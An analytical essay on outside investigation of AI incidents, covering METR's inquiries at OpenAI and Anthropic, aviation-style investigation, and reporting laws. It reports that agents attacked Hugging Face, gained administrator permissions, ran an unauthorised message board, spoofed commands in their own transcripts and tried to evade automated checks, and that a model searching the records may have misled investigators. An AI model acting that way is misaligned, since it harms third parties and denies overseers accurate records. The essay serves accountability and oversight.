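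METR learned only on that third visit that agents had successfully spoofed commands in their own transcripts. Until then, it had also thought that "PHASEONE" was a project stage, when it was the name of the agent that coordinated much of the work. A report published after the first visit would have answered the question about concealment without its most important finding. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI hiding anything, because a search for signs of intrusion is more likely to find agents that intruded, and an agent experimenting with its own transcript might show few such signs.

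Critics thought the scope was far too narrow. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Both were outside METR's scope, as was whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face. METR also could not rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. This was a reasonable precaution and preserved the evidence, but it meant that METR had to explain the agents' motives mainly from what they wrote, the same method that led to Anthropic's mistake in July.

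The criticism is fair about causes but less fair about the sequence of events, because METR eventually got most of the records it needed for the period in scope. OpenAI extended a two-day visit to six days to make that possible.

### Outside people, inside models

The investigators were outsiders, but OpenAI's models did nearly all the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, searched and summarised the transcripts, and the related model GPT-5.6 Terra sorted the messages by topic. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR says it had to defer to them substantially. An outside team that works this way may ask better questions than the developer would, but the answers it gets have the same blind spots as those the developer would get.

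METR's count of 96 transcripts with spoofed commands came from a search by Sol that missed the spoofing done by the agent that had founded the message board. METR therefore expects the true number to be somewhat higher but doesn't know by how much, and another search by Sol would be a poor way to find out.

OpenAI could fairly easily improve the investigation by having an open-weight model from another developer read 100 of the same transcripts on OpenAI's premises, so that no data leaves the company. If that model found spoofing that Sol had missed, people could check those cases and roughly estimate how many Sol had missed elsewhere. This would also test whether Sol was especially lenient in judging agents like itself.

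OpenAI also controlled how quickly the team could work. It raised METR's limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one search through all 1,300 would take 2.7 hours at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. METR ran twelve of these searches, which at the lower limit would have taken about 33 hours of a two-day visit.

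The outside investigators' independence showed in what they published. They described Sol's charitable readings and warned that Sol might have misled them, which a company would have less reason to print about its own product. But they were still under pressure. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information and commented on the report's emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits it was conscious that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the same bias would affect every investigator who needs an invitation.

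### Vetoes and redactions at Anthropic

METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Its *Updates* list, last updated on 5 November 2026, includes no report on them. The list does include reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, which show the kind of terms an outside evaluator has had to accept from the company.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication, but it did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was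 weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because vetoed reviews never appear. If outsiders write ten reviews of a company, four of them critical, and the company vetoes three of those four, the public sees seven reviews, only one of them critical. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but readers cannot check. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for later work.

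METR had much better access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the team of three at OpenAI.

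Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

These terms did not prevent METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, nobody else can check the reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second outside group with the same access could form its own view before seeing METR's. Without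 a second analysis for comparison, the public has no way to notice a mistake in the first.

### The air-accident model

For decades, aviation investigators have also had to investigate companies that know far more about the machine than anyone else. Under the international rules, Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and it must not assign blame. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built can send representatives.

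The investigating authority has to be independent of the aviation regulator as well as the airline, because the regulator may have approved the part that failed. In the United States, Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1975 for a similar reason.

AI investigations can involve a similar conflict of interest. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before agents running Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face. If METR were asked whether testing before release should have revealed the problem, it would have to judge its own work. The conflict was small in this case because only about 5% of the agents ran Sol and the question was outside the investigation's scope. It will come up again because the organisations best able to investigate models are usually the ones that test them.

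The NTSB still needs the manufacturer's help. It lets companies and unions with relevant expertise join an investigation as "parties". Parties provide facts and engineers and can propose findings, but only the board decides the probable cause. They can't send lawyers or insurers as representatives, or release information about the investigation without permission. In June 2024, the NTSB found that Boeing had given reporters non-public details of the investigation into a panel that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and it stopped sharing the information it produced with Boeing. In the investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, the company under investigation decided what the investigators could publish.

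The NTSB also controls the evidence. Operators must preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes charge of them, and its own laboratory reads the flight recorders. By contrast, OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator permissions on the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. The closest thing to a flight recorder would be a continuous copy of transcripts and network logs, stored where the agents can't reach it. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as security-critical infrastructure.

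The comparison with aviation has limits. A plane crash is obvious, but a developer can overlook an AI incident for months. Unlike flight recorder data, a transcript may contain the agent's own persuasive account of its conduct. And while NTSB engineers can examine a broken part, nobody can yet reliably determine why a model acted as it did by examining its internals.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

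The definition is narrow. Three of its four categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack meets the definition. The agents did try to evade OpenAI's automated checks, but METR found little reasoning about deceiving people.

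The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It also calls for an analysis of the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and requires developers to keep their documentation for at least five years.

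For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine, Article 73 requires the provider to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The delay makes little difference to incidents like those of 2026, which mostly involved general-purpose models in tests and internal use. It would make sense to apply the same limit on alterations to these models, because a developer that retrains or deletes a model after an incident may destroy the best evidence of what happened.

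New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours. All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to suspect it, so a company with weak monitoring can report fewer incidents and still meet them.

None of these laws requires an independent investigation after an incident. The AI Act comes closest, because the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and can demand access to it, including its source code. This could give outsiders the access METR asked for in July, even if the developer hasn't invited them. But the Commission doesn't have to use these powers after an incident.

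The laws also don't address AI investigators. A developer can have the model that caused an incident search the records, explain the cause and draft the report to the regulator, without having to say so. A modest first step would be to require developers to disclose in each report which models read the evidence, how those models are related to the model under investigation, and how much of their work people checked.

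### Objections to outside investigations

Developers' strongest objection is confidentiality. A transcript can reveal how a company trains its models, and sharing it with an outside group gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Working on the developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, reduces the risk of theft. Separate rules for what investigators may see and what they may publish also help. Redacting a trade secret from the public report protects it just as well when a second investigator or a government body has read the full version.

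Cost is less of an obstacle for rare, serious incidents. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing in six days. At that price, 100 investigations would cost $40 million, excluding salaries, while METR recently raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for all its work. The larger problem is that OpenAI provided the computing credits for an investigation of OpenAI, and could have stopped providing them. If developers paid into a common fund instead, investigators could pay for whichever models they wanted and run them for as long as they needed.

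Money won't quickly produce more investigators, because few people can both follow a complicated break-in by hundreds of agents and understand how a model's training might have caused it. Many of them work for the developers, so strict rules against conflicts of interest could leave almost nobody to investigate. One compromise is the NTSB's party system, in which the developer's engineers would explain how its systems work and outsiders would write the conclusions. The engineers could also challenge those conclusions in public, as parties to an air-accident investigation can by submitting their own proposed findings.

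Outside investigations also take time. A developer has to contain an incident at once, but it can do that without knowing the cause. Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack 28 days after agreeing the terms, so the first deadline looks realistic for AI. A year is too long for the final report, because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. A second report after two or three months could cover the causes if the developer keeps the model and lets the investigators run it.
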